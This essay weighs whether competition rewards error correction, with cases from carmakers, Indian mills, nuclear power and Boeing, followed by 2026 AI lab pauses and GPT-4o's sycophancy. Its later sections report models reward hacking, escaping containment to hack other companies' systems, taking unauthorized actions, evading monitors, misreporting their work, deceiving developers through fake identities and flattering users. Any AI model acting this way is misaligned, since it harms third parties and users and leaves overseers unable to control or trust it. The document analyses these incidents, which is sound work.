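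GM had given its workers little reason for such trust. In 1984 it proposed teams and joint problem-solving, but a leaked memo then suggested that it planned to use them to cut jobs. At a GM parts plant in Trenton, New Jersey, which Helper visited in 1990, workers sent in many suggestions and filled in quality charts. Managers had not assigned anybody to respond, and the workers soon went back to their old habits.

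GM's attempts to reorganize also ran into the kind of trouble that Hannan and Freeman warned about. In 1984 it merged its car divisions into two groups to design new models faster. The merger broke up informal agreements that junior managers had used to get around the company's bureaucracy, and work slowed further. Heavy losses in 1991 finally convinced most of the company that it had to change, but also used up some of the money it needed to do so.

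Between 1980 and 2009, GM's share of the American market fell from 46% to 20%, a little under one percentage point a year, while Toyota's rose from about 6% to about 17%. The weaknesses of GM's cars probably cost it more than its retired workers' pensions and health care, which many people blame for its decline. In 2000 GM's cars sold for $3,000 less on average than comparable Toyotas and Hondas, while pensions and health care for retired workers came to about $1,600 a car in 2005. That cost per car was also high partly because GM was selling fewer cars.

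Competition therefore rewarded the company that corrected its errors, but it did so slowly. Helper and Henderson suggest that GM's managers had little experience of strong rivals, because American car makers had competed only gently in the 1950s and 1960s. Competition also didn't drive GM out of the market. When GM went bankrupt in 2009, the American government put in about $50 billion and eventually lost more than $10 billion of it. In 2024 GM still sold more vehicles in the United States than Toyota did.

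The case of Toyota and GM is weaker evidence against the theory of inertia than it first seems, because Toyota kept its basic production system for decades, while GM had to change its core.

Customers also rewarded Toyota mainly for fixing faults that they could notice. In 2014 Toyota agreed to pay $1.2 billion to settle a criminal charge that it had misled the public about cars that accelerated unintentionally. That year GM recalled about 2.6 million cars whose ignition switches could slip out of position, cutting the engine and disabling the airbags. Some of GM's engineers had known about the problem for roughly a decade, but neither losing customers nor going bankrupt had forced the company to deal with it.

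### Indian textile mills

GM's decline may have had causes that nobody has measured. *Does Management Matter?* (Bloom, Eifert and colleagues, 2011) avoided this problem by using a randomized trial, which covered 28 plants at 17 textile firms near Mumbai. Consultants spent a month diagnosing problems at every plant, then four more months at a randomly chosen group of plants, helping managers adopt 38 standard practices.

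Many of these practices were ways of finding errors and tracing their causes. For example, managers recorded each cloth defect by type, reviewed the records daily, and noted why each machine had broken down. Before the trial, plants used 19% of their labour on average for checking and mending cloth.

J-PAL's *Increasing Firm Productivity through Management Consulting Services in India* reports final results in which defects fell by about half, output rose by 9.4%, and productivity rose by 16.6% within a year. Annual profits rose by an estimated $325,000 per plant. The consulting would have cost about $250,000 at market rates, so a plant could have recovered the money in about nine months. The profit figure is uncertain because the owners would not show their accounts and the researchers had to calculate profits from changes in defects, stocks and output.

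The owners could have made many of these improvements years earlier. The practices cost less than $3,000 per firm to introduce, apart from the consultants' fees, and paid off quickly, so the owners were not caught in the capability trap. Mostly, they did not know they had a problem. They had never heard of about 15% of the practices. The most common obstacle was a mistaken belief that a practice would not be profitable, which explained slightly over 45% of the gaps at the start. Owners who kept no record of defects often said their cloth was as good as that of other local mills, which may have been true, but the local standard was very poor.

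These firms had typically been in business for 20 years, long enough for better-run competitors to replace them. Bloom and colleagues give several reasons why this had not happened. Owners gave real authority only to relatives, because the Indian courts were too slow to recover money from a manager who stole it. A firm could therefore grow only as far as the family could supervise it. Firm size had a correlation of 0.69 with the number of brothers and sons a leading director had, but only 0.22 with the quality of management. The best-managed firm had a single production plant, largely because its owner had no brothers or sons to help run another. A 50% tariff also protected the mills from Chinese cloth, and few new firms entered the industry.

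Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues (2020), in *Do Management Interventions Last?*, returned to the plants nine years after the experiment. The plants that had received the full treatment had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted, often because a manager had left or the directors lacked time. They still used significantly more of the practices than the control plants. Many practices had spread to other plants within the same firm, but few had spread to other firms.

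The trial was small, and only 17 of the 66 firms the consultants first contacted agreed to take part, but it is good evidence that firms can compete for decades without making profitable corrections. AI labs probably copy one another faster than the mills did, since their researchers publish papers and change employers. But a lab that judges its safety tests only against those of its competitors could make the same mistake as the mill owners.

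### Car recalls in the United States

A car maker can recall a faulty model voluntarily or wait until the government forces it to. Researchers had disagreed about whether companies learn more from voluntary or forced recalls. A company that chose to act may investigate the fault more seriously than one under orders, which may become defensive. But a government order may push an inert company to change.

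Haunschild and Rhee (2004), in *The Role of Volition in Organizational Learning*, examined all recalls by makers that sold passenger cars in the United States between 1966 and 1999. Voluntary recalls reduced a maker's later forced recalls more than forced recalls did. They attribute this at least partly to shallower learning after forced recalls. The effect differed between makers with a wide range of cars and specialized makers.

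Forced recalls may fall because a carmaker has learned to act before the regulator does, rather than because it is building better cars. The public would still benefit, since faulty cars would come off the road sooner. But this possibility makes the study weaker evidence that voluntary correction fixes the causes of faults.

Even if companies learn more from voluntary recalls, investors may punish them for issuing one. In *The Liability of Good Reputation*, Rhee and Haunschild (2006) studied market reactions to recalls between 1975 and 1999 and found that carmakers with better reputations suffered larger penalties. Buyers who expect a car to be reliable are more disappointed when it isn't. The penalty was milder for specialized carmakers and for those with few equally reputable rivals that buyers could turn to.

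If the same is true of AI, a lab known for safety would lose more by admitting a fault than a lab known for carelessness. That would weaken the race to the top, because the labs that others are supposed to copy would have the most to lose from disclosure. A lab known for safety would have some protection as long as no competitor had an equally good reputation.

The timing of recalls suggests that car makers know about these penalties. *Hiding in the Herd*, a study summarized by the trade magazine Ratchet+Wrench, examined 3,117 recalls between 1966 and 2013. It found that 73% came in clusters, which averaged 34 days and 7.6 recalls. The maker that began a cluster suffered a 67% larger fall in its share price than the makers that followed. A maker that waits for another to go first could therefore avoid about 40% of the penalty.

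Some clusters of recalls may have innocent causes, such as a faulty part that one supplier sold to several makers. But if makers do delay recalls until a competitor's recall makes their own less conspicuous, people keep driving faulty cars in the meantime. AI labs that found the same weakness in their models could be tempted to delay similarly.

Publicity can also push firms to correct errors. *The Effects of the News Media on a Firm's Voluntary Product Recalls* (2022) reports that news coverage influences voluntary recalls of products with severe faults, but not forced recalls. It concludes that the news media improve public safety by influencing managers' decisions. But journalists can't report a fault that only the company knows about, so this pressure works best on errors that have already begun to show.

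### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost cooling water through a valve that had stuck open. Operators misread their instruments and reduced the flow of emergency cooling water, and part of the core melted. Eighteen months earlier, operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had made the same mistake after a valve stuck in the same way, but they realized it in time. The operators at Three Mile Island were never taught the lesson from that incident.

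By the end of that year, the companies that ran America's reactors had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), partly to pass on such lessons. INPO's inspection teams, which include staff on loan from other companies, visit each plant about every two years and grade it from 1 to 5. INPO keeps the grades from the public but shares them with the heads of the other companies, and the industry's joint insurer considers them when it sets premiums.

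Ordinary competition could not have done this. Most power companies at the time sold electricity at regulated prices in their own territories, so a company that ran its reactors badly seldom lost customers to one that ran them well. The companies cooperated because another accident anywhere could have turned the public and the government against all of them. Joseph Rees called his 1994 book about INPO *Hostages of Each Other*.

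The law also makes them share some of the financial risk. If the damage from an accident exceeds the insurance of the company responsible, the owners of all large reactors must contribute, up to a limit for each reactor. With 100 reactors, an owner of one would pay 1% of the excess whether the accident happened at its own plant or another owner's. This gives owners a reason to watch each other closely. It gives them less reason to look after their own plants than full liability would, although an owner that has an accident also loses its reactor.

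The industry's record improved, with unplanned automatic shutdowns falling from roughly seven a year per reactor in 1980 to less than one by the end of the 1990s. Federal regulators also tightened their rules after the accident, so it is hard to say how much of this was due to INPO. The institute could not always persuade plants to change. It had criticized the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years before the regulator closed it in 1987 because operators were sleeping on duty.

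In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014), the economist Catherine Hausman tested whether stronger commercial incentives would undo this progress. Beginning in 1999, regulated utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to companies that sold electricity at market prices. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety to increase their profits. Hausman compared changes in safety at these reactors with changes at reactors that were not sold. Safety did not get worse after the sales, and on some measures it improved.

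One likely reason is that many safety problems also interrupt production. A regulated utility could often recover the cost of an idle reactor from its customers, but the new owners lost revenue every day a reactor was down, so they had good reason to fix a faulty pump before it caused a shutdown. The sales also allowed selection among operators without plant closures, since a plant could pass from a poor operator to a better one.

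Hausman's findings may not extend to faults that don't interrupt production, and Hausman's measures could not include the risk of accidents too rare to appear in the data. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse discovered that acid had eaten almost through the steel lid of the reactor. The regulator had wanted the plant to shut down for an inspection by the end of 2001, but the owner had persuaded it to allow several more weeks of operation. Looking for the damage meant losing revenue immediately, while the reactor ran normally with the damage undetected.

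### Boeing's 737 MAX

Boeing began work on the 737 MAX in 2011, when its only large competitor, Airbus, was winning orders with a more efficient version of the A320. Boeing fitted larger engines to an old design instead of developing a new aircraft. The engines changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added software that could push the nose down automatically. The software relied on a single sensor at a time.

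Boeing wanted to spare airlines the expense of simulator training for pilots, and promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if such training proved necessary. The promise gave Boeing a reason to play down the new software.

Some employees had noticed problems before anybody died. In 2017 engineers found that a warning light meant to show when two sensors disagreed did not work on most of the aircraft. Boeing decided that the fault did not affect safety and planned to fix it in 2020. In the summer of 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the factory, urged Boeing to stop production because exhausted workers were falling behind and making mistakes, but Boeing kept the line running. Any worker on Toyota's line could have started such a stoppage by pulling a cord. The official investigations of the crashes concentrated on the software rather than on conditions in the factory.

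In October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia after a false sensor reading caused software to push the plane's nose down repeatedly. America's aviation regulator estimated that, without a repair, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, but it let airlines keep flying the planes while Boeing worked on the software. In March 2019 a second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, bringing the death toll to 346. Regulators around the world then grounded the aircraft, and the American ban lasted 20 months.

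Boeing estimated that grounding the 737 MAX cost it about $20 billion directly. It also dismissed its chief executive and agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge, although that sum included compensation it had already promised to airlines. Repairing the software before the first flight would have been far cheaper.

In 2018 Boeing delivered 806 airliners and Airbus delivered 800. In 2024, the year a panel blew out of a 737 MAX because workers had left out its bolts, Boeing delivered 348 and Airbus 766. Boeing's share of the two companies' deliveries fell from 50% to 31% in six years, a much faster decline than GM's. The pandemic, a strike at Boeing, and regulators' restrictions on flying and production all contributed to the decline.

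Boeing still survived. Airbus had sold its most popular aircraft years in advance, so an airline that cancelled its Boeing orders would have had to join a long queue and then retrain its pilots and mechanics. Boeing also earned about a third of its revenue from defence and space, mainly from the American government. In 2020 it borrowed $25 billion from investors, who seem to have expected it to last. Boeing lost much of its business to competition, but it was not replaced because Airbus, its only large competitor, could not supply all of Boeing's customers.

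### When correction wins

The table compares the five cases by how visible the errors were, who bore the consequences and how soon, and whether stronger firms could replace weak ones.

| Case | Could outsiders see the error? | Who paid, and when? | Could better firms take over? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toyota and GM | Yes, once they owned the car | Buyers at first, then GM over decades | Yes, but slowly | Toyota gained; the government rescued GM |
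| Indian mills | Yes, but the owners thought it normal | The mills, all the time | Hardly | Badly run mills survived |
| Car recalls | Often only after an announcement | Drivers at first, then the maker within days of a recall | Partly | Makers learned, but many waited for others |
| Nuclear power | Inspectors could | Owners of all reactors, after an accident at any | Plants could change owners after 1999 | Most of the industry improved |
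| 737 MAX | Not before the crashes | Passengers, then Boeing within months | No, Airbus was full | Boeing shrank but survived |

The cases differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of any one condition, but they don't support the idea that competition alone is enough to make firms correct their errors. The Indian mills bore the cost of their own defects and still did not correct them, because their owners compared themselves with neighbouring mills that did no better. Boeing had a strong competitor, and made its error partly because it wanted to catch up.

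Firms that corrected errors did best against competitors when customers noticed faults in everyday use and could switch to another supplier. Toyota's advantage fits this pattern. When customers could not see the faults, as at nuclear plants, correction depended on inspectors and on companies that stood to lose from one another's accidents.

AI development shares some of the conditions that helped Toyota. Programmers quickly notice if a model writes code that doesn't run, and many can move to another lab's model within days, whereas a car buyer may wait years before choosing again. For faults like this, competition should reward correction much faster among AI labs than it did among car makers.

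Other faults in AI models are more like the damage at Davis-Besse. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon, or that behaves well only when it recognizes a test, may work perfectly for almost every customer. Hausman's results offer little reassurance about such faults, because these don't interrupt the service the lab sells.

A weak lab would be easier to replace than Boeing but harder to replace than a weak mill under free trade. Several labs offer models of similar quality, and none has to spend years building a product for each new customer. However, a lab that gained millions of users overnight would need more computing power, which could take a long time to obtain. A government that relied on one lab for defence work might also prefer to rescue it, as the American government rescued GM.

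AI labs share the nuclear companies' fear that one firm's accident could bring strict rules for all of them, but they lack most of the arrangements that turned this fear into regular inspections. No American law makes them help pay for one another's accidents, and they have no equivalent of INPO's regular grades. The safety audits in the White House accord of September 2026 could develop into something similar if a bad result affected a lab's insurance or contracts. Without that, a lab that finds a hidden fault is in much the same position as Boeing in 2017, when fixing the broken warning light would have cost money and no airline had complained about it.

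## What did pausing or withholding a model cost AI labs in 2026?

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work in 2026 to repair faults in how they trained and tested models, and OpenAI cancelled a new model shortly before its planned launch. These decisions come closer than anything in the older industries to testing whether stopping puts a frontier lab at a competitive disadvantage.

### Repairs before the public incidents

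According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), staff noticed in February that a model called Mythos Preview was learning to earn rewards in training without doing its tasks properly. They discarded three days of training and changed the tasks that had taught the model to cheat.

The company was adding training tasks faster than it could check them, so in April it froze all changes to them for about a month. Staff flagged more than 10% of the tasks for problems such as misconfiguration or rewards a model could get by cheating, and reinstated those tasks only after fixing them.

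Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. By early summer, most teams had met the conditions for returning to their usual work. If the engineers were away for two months on average, the company gave up about 25 engineer-years of product work, mostly for improvements that customers would not see.

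Anthropic later tested the effect of faulty tasks by training a model on 80 tasks that allowed cheating. In simulations, this model tended to break out of its test environment and attack other companies' systems. Anthropic's released models did not behave as badly in the same simulations. So the April freeze seems to have dealt with one cause of dangerous behaviour, though Anthropic accepts that some faulty tasks still got through.

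### OpenAI's first pause

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped from a closed environment and broken into the systems of other companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company responded by immediately stopping its use of frontier models on research jobs that could execute code or use tools with internet access, then reviewing the jobs one by one.

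In August OpenAI found that it could no longer rule out that Astra, an unreleased model that had played no part in the intrusion, had "Critical" hacking ability under its safety framework. A model at that level could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI announced on 7 August that it was pausing any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. A White House official quoted in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company had told the government it planned to delay the model's release.

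On 18 August OpenAI said it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold, but smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*).

OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays" but gave no total. Experts told Forlini that the computing needed to investigate the intrusion probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. Monitoring is a more lasting expense, and OpenAI estimates that its new monitors use about 20% as much computing as the work they check. A lab with a fixed amount of computing for both can do only about 83% as much of that work as before (1/1.2).

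OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that, in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, the model received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as an earlier model. The delay can't explain all of this improvement, because some of it came from the data used in the earliest stage of training. OpenAI also found that the new model could sometimes evade its monitors when testers told it to try, and the company extended monitoring to customers' use of the model with tools.

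### Did either lab know that the other would pause?

OpenAI's disclosure in July prompted Anthropic to investigate its own tests. On 30 July Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. It stopped outside tests of its unreleased models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier reinforcement learning tasks for several weeks. The public learned of this only on 31 August, after most of the training had resumed, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). The next day Anthropic released two new models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

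This order of events resembles the clusters of car recalls, in which makers that followed another maker's recall suffered a smaller penalty. But Anthropic says it started looking only because of OpenAI's disclosure, so it may have been slow to check rather than waiting for another lab to disclose first.

Between the two companies' incident disclosures, more than 1,200 employees of leading labs published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). The signatories wrote that "intense competitive pressure" prevented any lab from slowing down alone. Amodei and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, signed the letter. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said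 the company had helped shape the wording.

*Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that some people in the industry thought the letter had led directly to the pauses. The letter may have made the pauses easier to defend, but it appeared on 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, and OpenAI had imposed its first restrictions immediately after the intrusion.

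Anthropic had good reason to know that OpenAI was pausing, because Altman had said publicly by 30 July that the intrusion had forced OpenAI to pause training. OpenAI had much less reason to expect Anthropic to pause. On 14 August Anthropic said that its most capable models would not require a pause if its safeguards were in place, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*. Anthropic later said it had paused its riskier training at around that time, so it may have meant only that it did not need a general pause.

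On the public evidence, OpenAI paused without expecting its main rival to pause too, although the companies could have talked privately. In the earlier example of two labs racing for a prize, a lab pauses alone if it thinks this will hardly reduce its chance of winning. That seems a plausible view of a two-week pause in part of OpenAI's training.

### A second pause and a cancelled model

The August repairs did not last long. On 20 September, one of OpenAI's research models escaped a restricted training environment and contacted an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and that a person acknowledged it three minutes later. OpenAI had become better at detecting such escapes, but the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone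 stopped it by hand.

On 25 September OpenAI paused training, evaluations and all tool-enabled runs of its most capable models. It abandoned the model that had escaped and planned a new training run to replace it. Hours earlier, the company had disclosed that its agents had also gone beyond their instructions on federal government websites. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) quotes the company's prediction that it would have to "hit pause" again.

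OpenAI had resumed reinforcement learning by 23 October, now without internet access, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. Before resuming, it used its strongest models to attack the new barriers. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that the models found ways out of hardened systems and new routes to the internet.

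During this second pause, OpenAI also cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model was less lazy than its predecessor but fell short on staying within its authorization and telling users what work it had done (Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*). It would continue a task without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools even when that might be unsafe.

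Gangwar (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* that news of the cancellation came out on 28 September, the day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, where the company might have announced the model. OpenAI kept the underlying base model for later versions, so it did not lose all the computing used for GPT-6.1 Astra. It later released two cheaper models, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra. GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November.

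### How much time the labs lost

The table gives the length of each interruption. OpenAI did not announce launch dates for GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Astra, so the figures for those models are bounds calculated from the dates above.

| Interruption | Time lost | What continued |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's freeze on changes to training tasks, April | About a month | Testing and repair of the tasks |
| OpenAI's pause in reinforcement learning, summer | Two weeks | Smaller runs, other research, product work |
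| Delay to GPT-6 Astra | Up to 27 days after 7 August | Work on Astra that met the new rules |
| Anthropic's pause in riskier reinforcement learning, August | Several weeks | Less risky training |
| OpenAI's second pause, from 25 September | Up to 28 days | Customers' use of released models |
| Cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra | 17 to 47 days, until GPT-6.2 Astra | Launches of cheaper models |

OpenAI's two pauses lasted up to six weeks in total, out of the thirteen weeks between 21 July and 23 October. That is a long time when its rivals release new models every few weeks. However, each pause stopped only part of OpenAI's training and, unlike the grounding of the 737 MAX, neither took a product away from customers.

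The cost of the time lost on OpenAI's largest run is harder to estimate. If the run was supposed to produce the company's next big advance, holding it back may cost more than everything else in the table, and the loss would not appear in sales until 2027.

### What customers did

Users reacted to the cancellation by promising to switch to Anthropic's models, according to *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026). But such promises are easy to make, and many of these users may have stayed. Some of those who did leave might have gone anyway. *GPT-6.1 delayed, DevDay expectations* (Reece, 2026), a comment by a software developer, mentions people who had already switched to Anthropic's new Opus 5.5 because of its price and quality.

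Price competition makes the effect of the pauses harder to see. Willison (2026) reports in *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol* that GPT-6.2 Astra costs $8 per million tokens (pieces of words) that a customer sends and $40 per million that the model writes. GPT-6 Astra cost $10 and $50. OpenAI may have cut its price by a fifth to win back lost customers, or it may just have been matching Anthropic, which had already cut the price of its Fable model by the same proportion, to the same level.

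The extra weeks did not guarantee a smooth launch either. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that early testers of GPT-6.2 Astra and its cheaper counterpart complained of unproductive loops, tasks that ended too soon and confusing answers. OpenAI thought some testers had missed its last-minute improvements.

Revenue is a better measure of what a pause cost than complaints are, but many other things affect it. In December 2026 Fortune wrote that OpenAI's revenue growth rate was reportedly stagnating. The pauses may have contributed, but so may the price cut, since after a 20% cut customers must buy 25% more for revenue to stay the same.

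### What happened in the rankings

Despite the delay to GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI claimed to have passed Anthropic when it released the model, as The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* reported. Delay may have been more damaging in the autumn, because Google DeepMind released four Gemini 4 models in the seven weeks to 18 November.

Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's index on 28 October, although only selected users had access to it. If OpenAI had kept to its plan, GPT-6.1 Astra would have been on sale by then or within days. Nobody outside OpenAI can say whether Astra would have scored higher than Carbon.

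By 18 November, Google's latest release, Gemini 4 Neon, ranked third behind Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra (Artificial Analysis, 2026, *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*). Anthropic and OpenAI had both announced pauses. At most, the rankings suggest that OpenAI lost a few weeks near the top, which could have affected customers who signed long contracts that month but probably mattered little to those who can switch at any time.

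### What investors and staff did

Anthropic's initial public offering on 19 November was the largest on record. The company sold 980 million shares at $83 each, raising about $81 billion, and the price rose 17% on the first day, according to the Associated Press (2026) in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. That valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion. Investors bought the shares after Anthropic had publicly described its pauses, its spring freeze and the incidents behind them.

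The sale shows that a pause of a few weeks did not deter investors. It doesn't show that they valued the caution, because they were also investing in a company with a leading model and very fast growth. The share price is too volatile to settle the question. It fell below $83 within a week and was about 45% above $83 by 4 December. Movements that large would hide an effect of a few per cent from a summer pause.

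Investors may object more to warnings than to pauses. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* mentions reports that some of Anthropic's investors wanted Amodei to talk less about AI's dangers, though another investor found the warnings credible. Jackson also saw signs that investors were reacting badly to talk about model safety.

Continuing without a pause would also have hurt OpenAI. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left if the company had not paused. Several senior safety staff had already left. The intrusions had also prompted a Senate investigation, and fifteen state attorneys general had ordered OpenAI to preserve evidence. Another escape with no visible response from the company might have had worse consequences.

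If Freedman is right, the pauses may have spared OpenAI more harm than they caused. This would also fit Amodei's view that recruits can penalize labs for errors that customers never see.

AI labs that pause together may face a legal risk that a lab pausing alone does not. TechSpot reports that Altman's support for Amodei's call for the industry to slow down helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit.

### The limits of two cases

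An experiment would compare labs that paused with similar labs that found the same faults and carried on. Some labs may have carried on, but they would have little reason to say so. Meta reported similar escapes by its own models, but it was already behind OpenAI and Anthropic, so any difference in its later results could have many explanations.

The two labs also partly paused in the same summer, so neither was paused for long while its main rival continued at full speed.

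Even a real penalty would be hard to detect. Suppose the cancellation cost OpenAI 1% of its revenue for a quarter, while new products, price cuts and Google's releases moved revenue up or down by 10%. Nobody could isolate the 1%. But a lab that lost that much every quarter could, over several years, fall well behind a rival that did not.

The pauses are also a poor test of Hannan and Freeman's warning about structural change, because neither lab replaced its basic technology or market. The closest either came to a change in authority was OpenAI's rule that safety, security and research staff should pause an activity if they cannot dismiss a serious alert within 30 minutes. The September escape suggests that the company had not yet made this rule a reliable routine.

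### Affordable correction or damage control

People who think that selection favours error correction can point out that OpenAI gave up weeks of its most important training and a planned flagship model, yet still had one of the best models on the market in November. Anthropic took engineers off its products for months and then raised more money in its initial public offering than any company before it. Outside pressure cannot explain everything the two labs did, because Anthropic's April freeze came before the public incidents and OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra because of its own tests.

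The timing of the other pauses suggests a less generous explanation. Until its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI applied its closest monitoring only to the work it considered riskiest. Anthropic did not search properly for similar incidents until OpenAI admitted one. Both companies then paused for only weeks and kept their products on sale. Nolan describes them as competing to look the most attentive to safety without slowing so much that they lost customers. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a non-profit on AI standards, told Nolan that the industry needed predictable pacing that outsiders could verify, "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

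Customers would also have noticed the faults in GPT-6.1 Astra. A business whose AI agent uses tools without permission, then gives a false account of its work, will complain or cancel its contract. OpenAI therefore had a commercial reason to hold the model back, so its cancellation is weak evidence of how labs treat errors that don't lose them business. The April freeze is better evidence, since few customers would have heard of faulty training tasks. But broken tasks also waste computing power and train bad behavior into a model, so repairing them probably improved the product too.

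On the day news broke that OpenAI had cancelled the successor to GPT-6 Astra, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Astra had carried out unauthorized attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. According to Jackson, Astra had invented identities to deceive software developers and posted from fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews. OpenAI kept Astra on sale. Withdrawing it would have immediately taken the company's best model away from paying customers, whereas cancelling its successor only made them wait a few weeks for something better.

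## Do users reward the correction of a deployed model?

Correcting a model that people already use is harder than cancelling one before its release, because some users may like the fault. OpenAI discovered this with GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT until August 2025.

### An update that users preferred

In April 2025, OpenAI was choosing among several versions of an update to GPT-4o. It tested the versions that scored best on intelligence and safety with small groups of users. Users preferred the answers from one version, which staff called HH, and were more likely to come back daily, four employees told the New York Times for its investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025).

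The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH felt wrong because it did too much to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly. But OpenAI's launch checks did not include a test for sycophancy, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022. Managers weighed good results from users against the impressions of a few testers and chose to launch. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes that decision as "the wrong call".

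OpenAI's ChatGPT update reached all users on Friday 25 April, and the most vocal of them hated it. One jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. OpenAI edited the system prompt on Sunday night to reduce the flattery and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

OpenAI thought that several changes had together made the model sycophantic by weakening the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. One of the changes added a reward in reinforcement learning based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company promised to test for sycophancy before each launch, give testers' impressions more weight, and block a launch over behavioural faults even if users liked the model.

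Within about a week, OpenAI had patched the model, withdrawn it and announced new launch rules. Users' complaints led it to remove the most ridiculous flattery, but the version it restored, from late March, was still sycophantic, though less so. OpenAI kept that version because going back further would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

The milder form of flattery may have done more harm. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalized and three died. These cases do not prove that flattery caused the crises, but the April complaints, which were mostly mockery, did little to prevent this sort of harm.

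### Removal and restoration

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which validated users less and pushed back against delusions. As Willison noted at the time, OpenAI removed the old model from ChatGPT without warning. The backlash from users was huge, according to Platformer, and OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. Kellogg (2025) reproduces a post in which Altman wrote that suddenly withdrawing models "that users depended on in their workflows was a mistake".

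According to OpenAI (2026), some subscribers protested because they preferred GPT-4o's warmth, and others because they needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to another model. The second group wanted reliability in the organizational ecologists' sense and might have protested just as much if the old model had been cold and the new one warm. So the protests don't show how many people wanted flattery.

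The journalists Hill and Valentino-DeVries found that managers blamed the safer model for weak growth. In October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the new version wasn't connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI told the journalists that it aimed for "healthy engagement" and tracked return visits because they showed that people found ChatGPT useful.

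Turley's message is evidence of what managers believed, but the reports give no figure for users lost because of the correction, and Google's chatbot was improving in the same months. Still, the belief affected what OpenAI did next. In December, Altman told employees to pause side projects for eight weeks and improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals", according to *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025). These signals include the one-click ratings that had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic. Altman thought OpenAI had dealt with the worst effects of training on the signals. One person who had worked on GPT-4o said the signals had produced a "'wow' bump" in daily use.

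Altman told staff that by early 2026 ChatGPT was again growing by more than 10% a month (The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is growing again, plans new model this week*). GPT-4o had stopped being the default half a year earlier, so a less flattering product could evidently grow fast. But in those months OpenAI had also made the newer models friendlier and let users adjust their warmth, so users may have been responding to the correction or to its partial reversal.

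### The slow retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI finally removed GPT-4o from ordinary ChatGPT accounts on 13 February 2026. It said that only 0.1% of users were still choosing the model each day. Fortune (2026) estimated this at about 100,000 people. The figure understates how many people liked GPT-4o, because only subscribers paying at least $20 a month could use it, and they had to select it from a menu for every new chat. More than 20,000 people signed petitions against the retirement.

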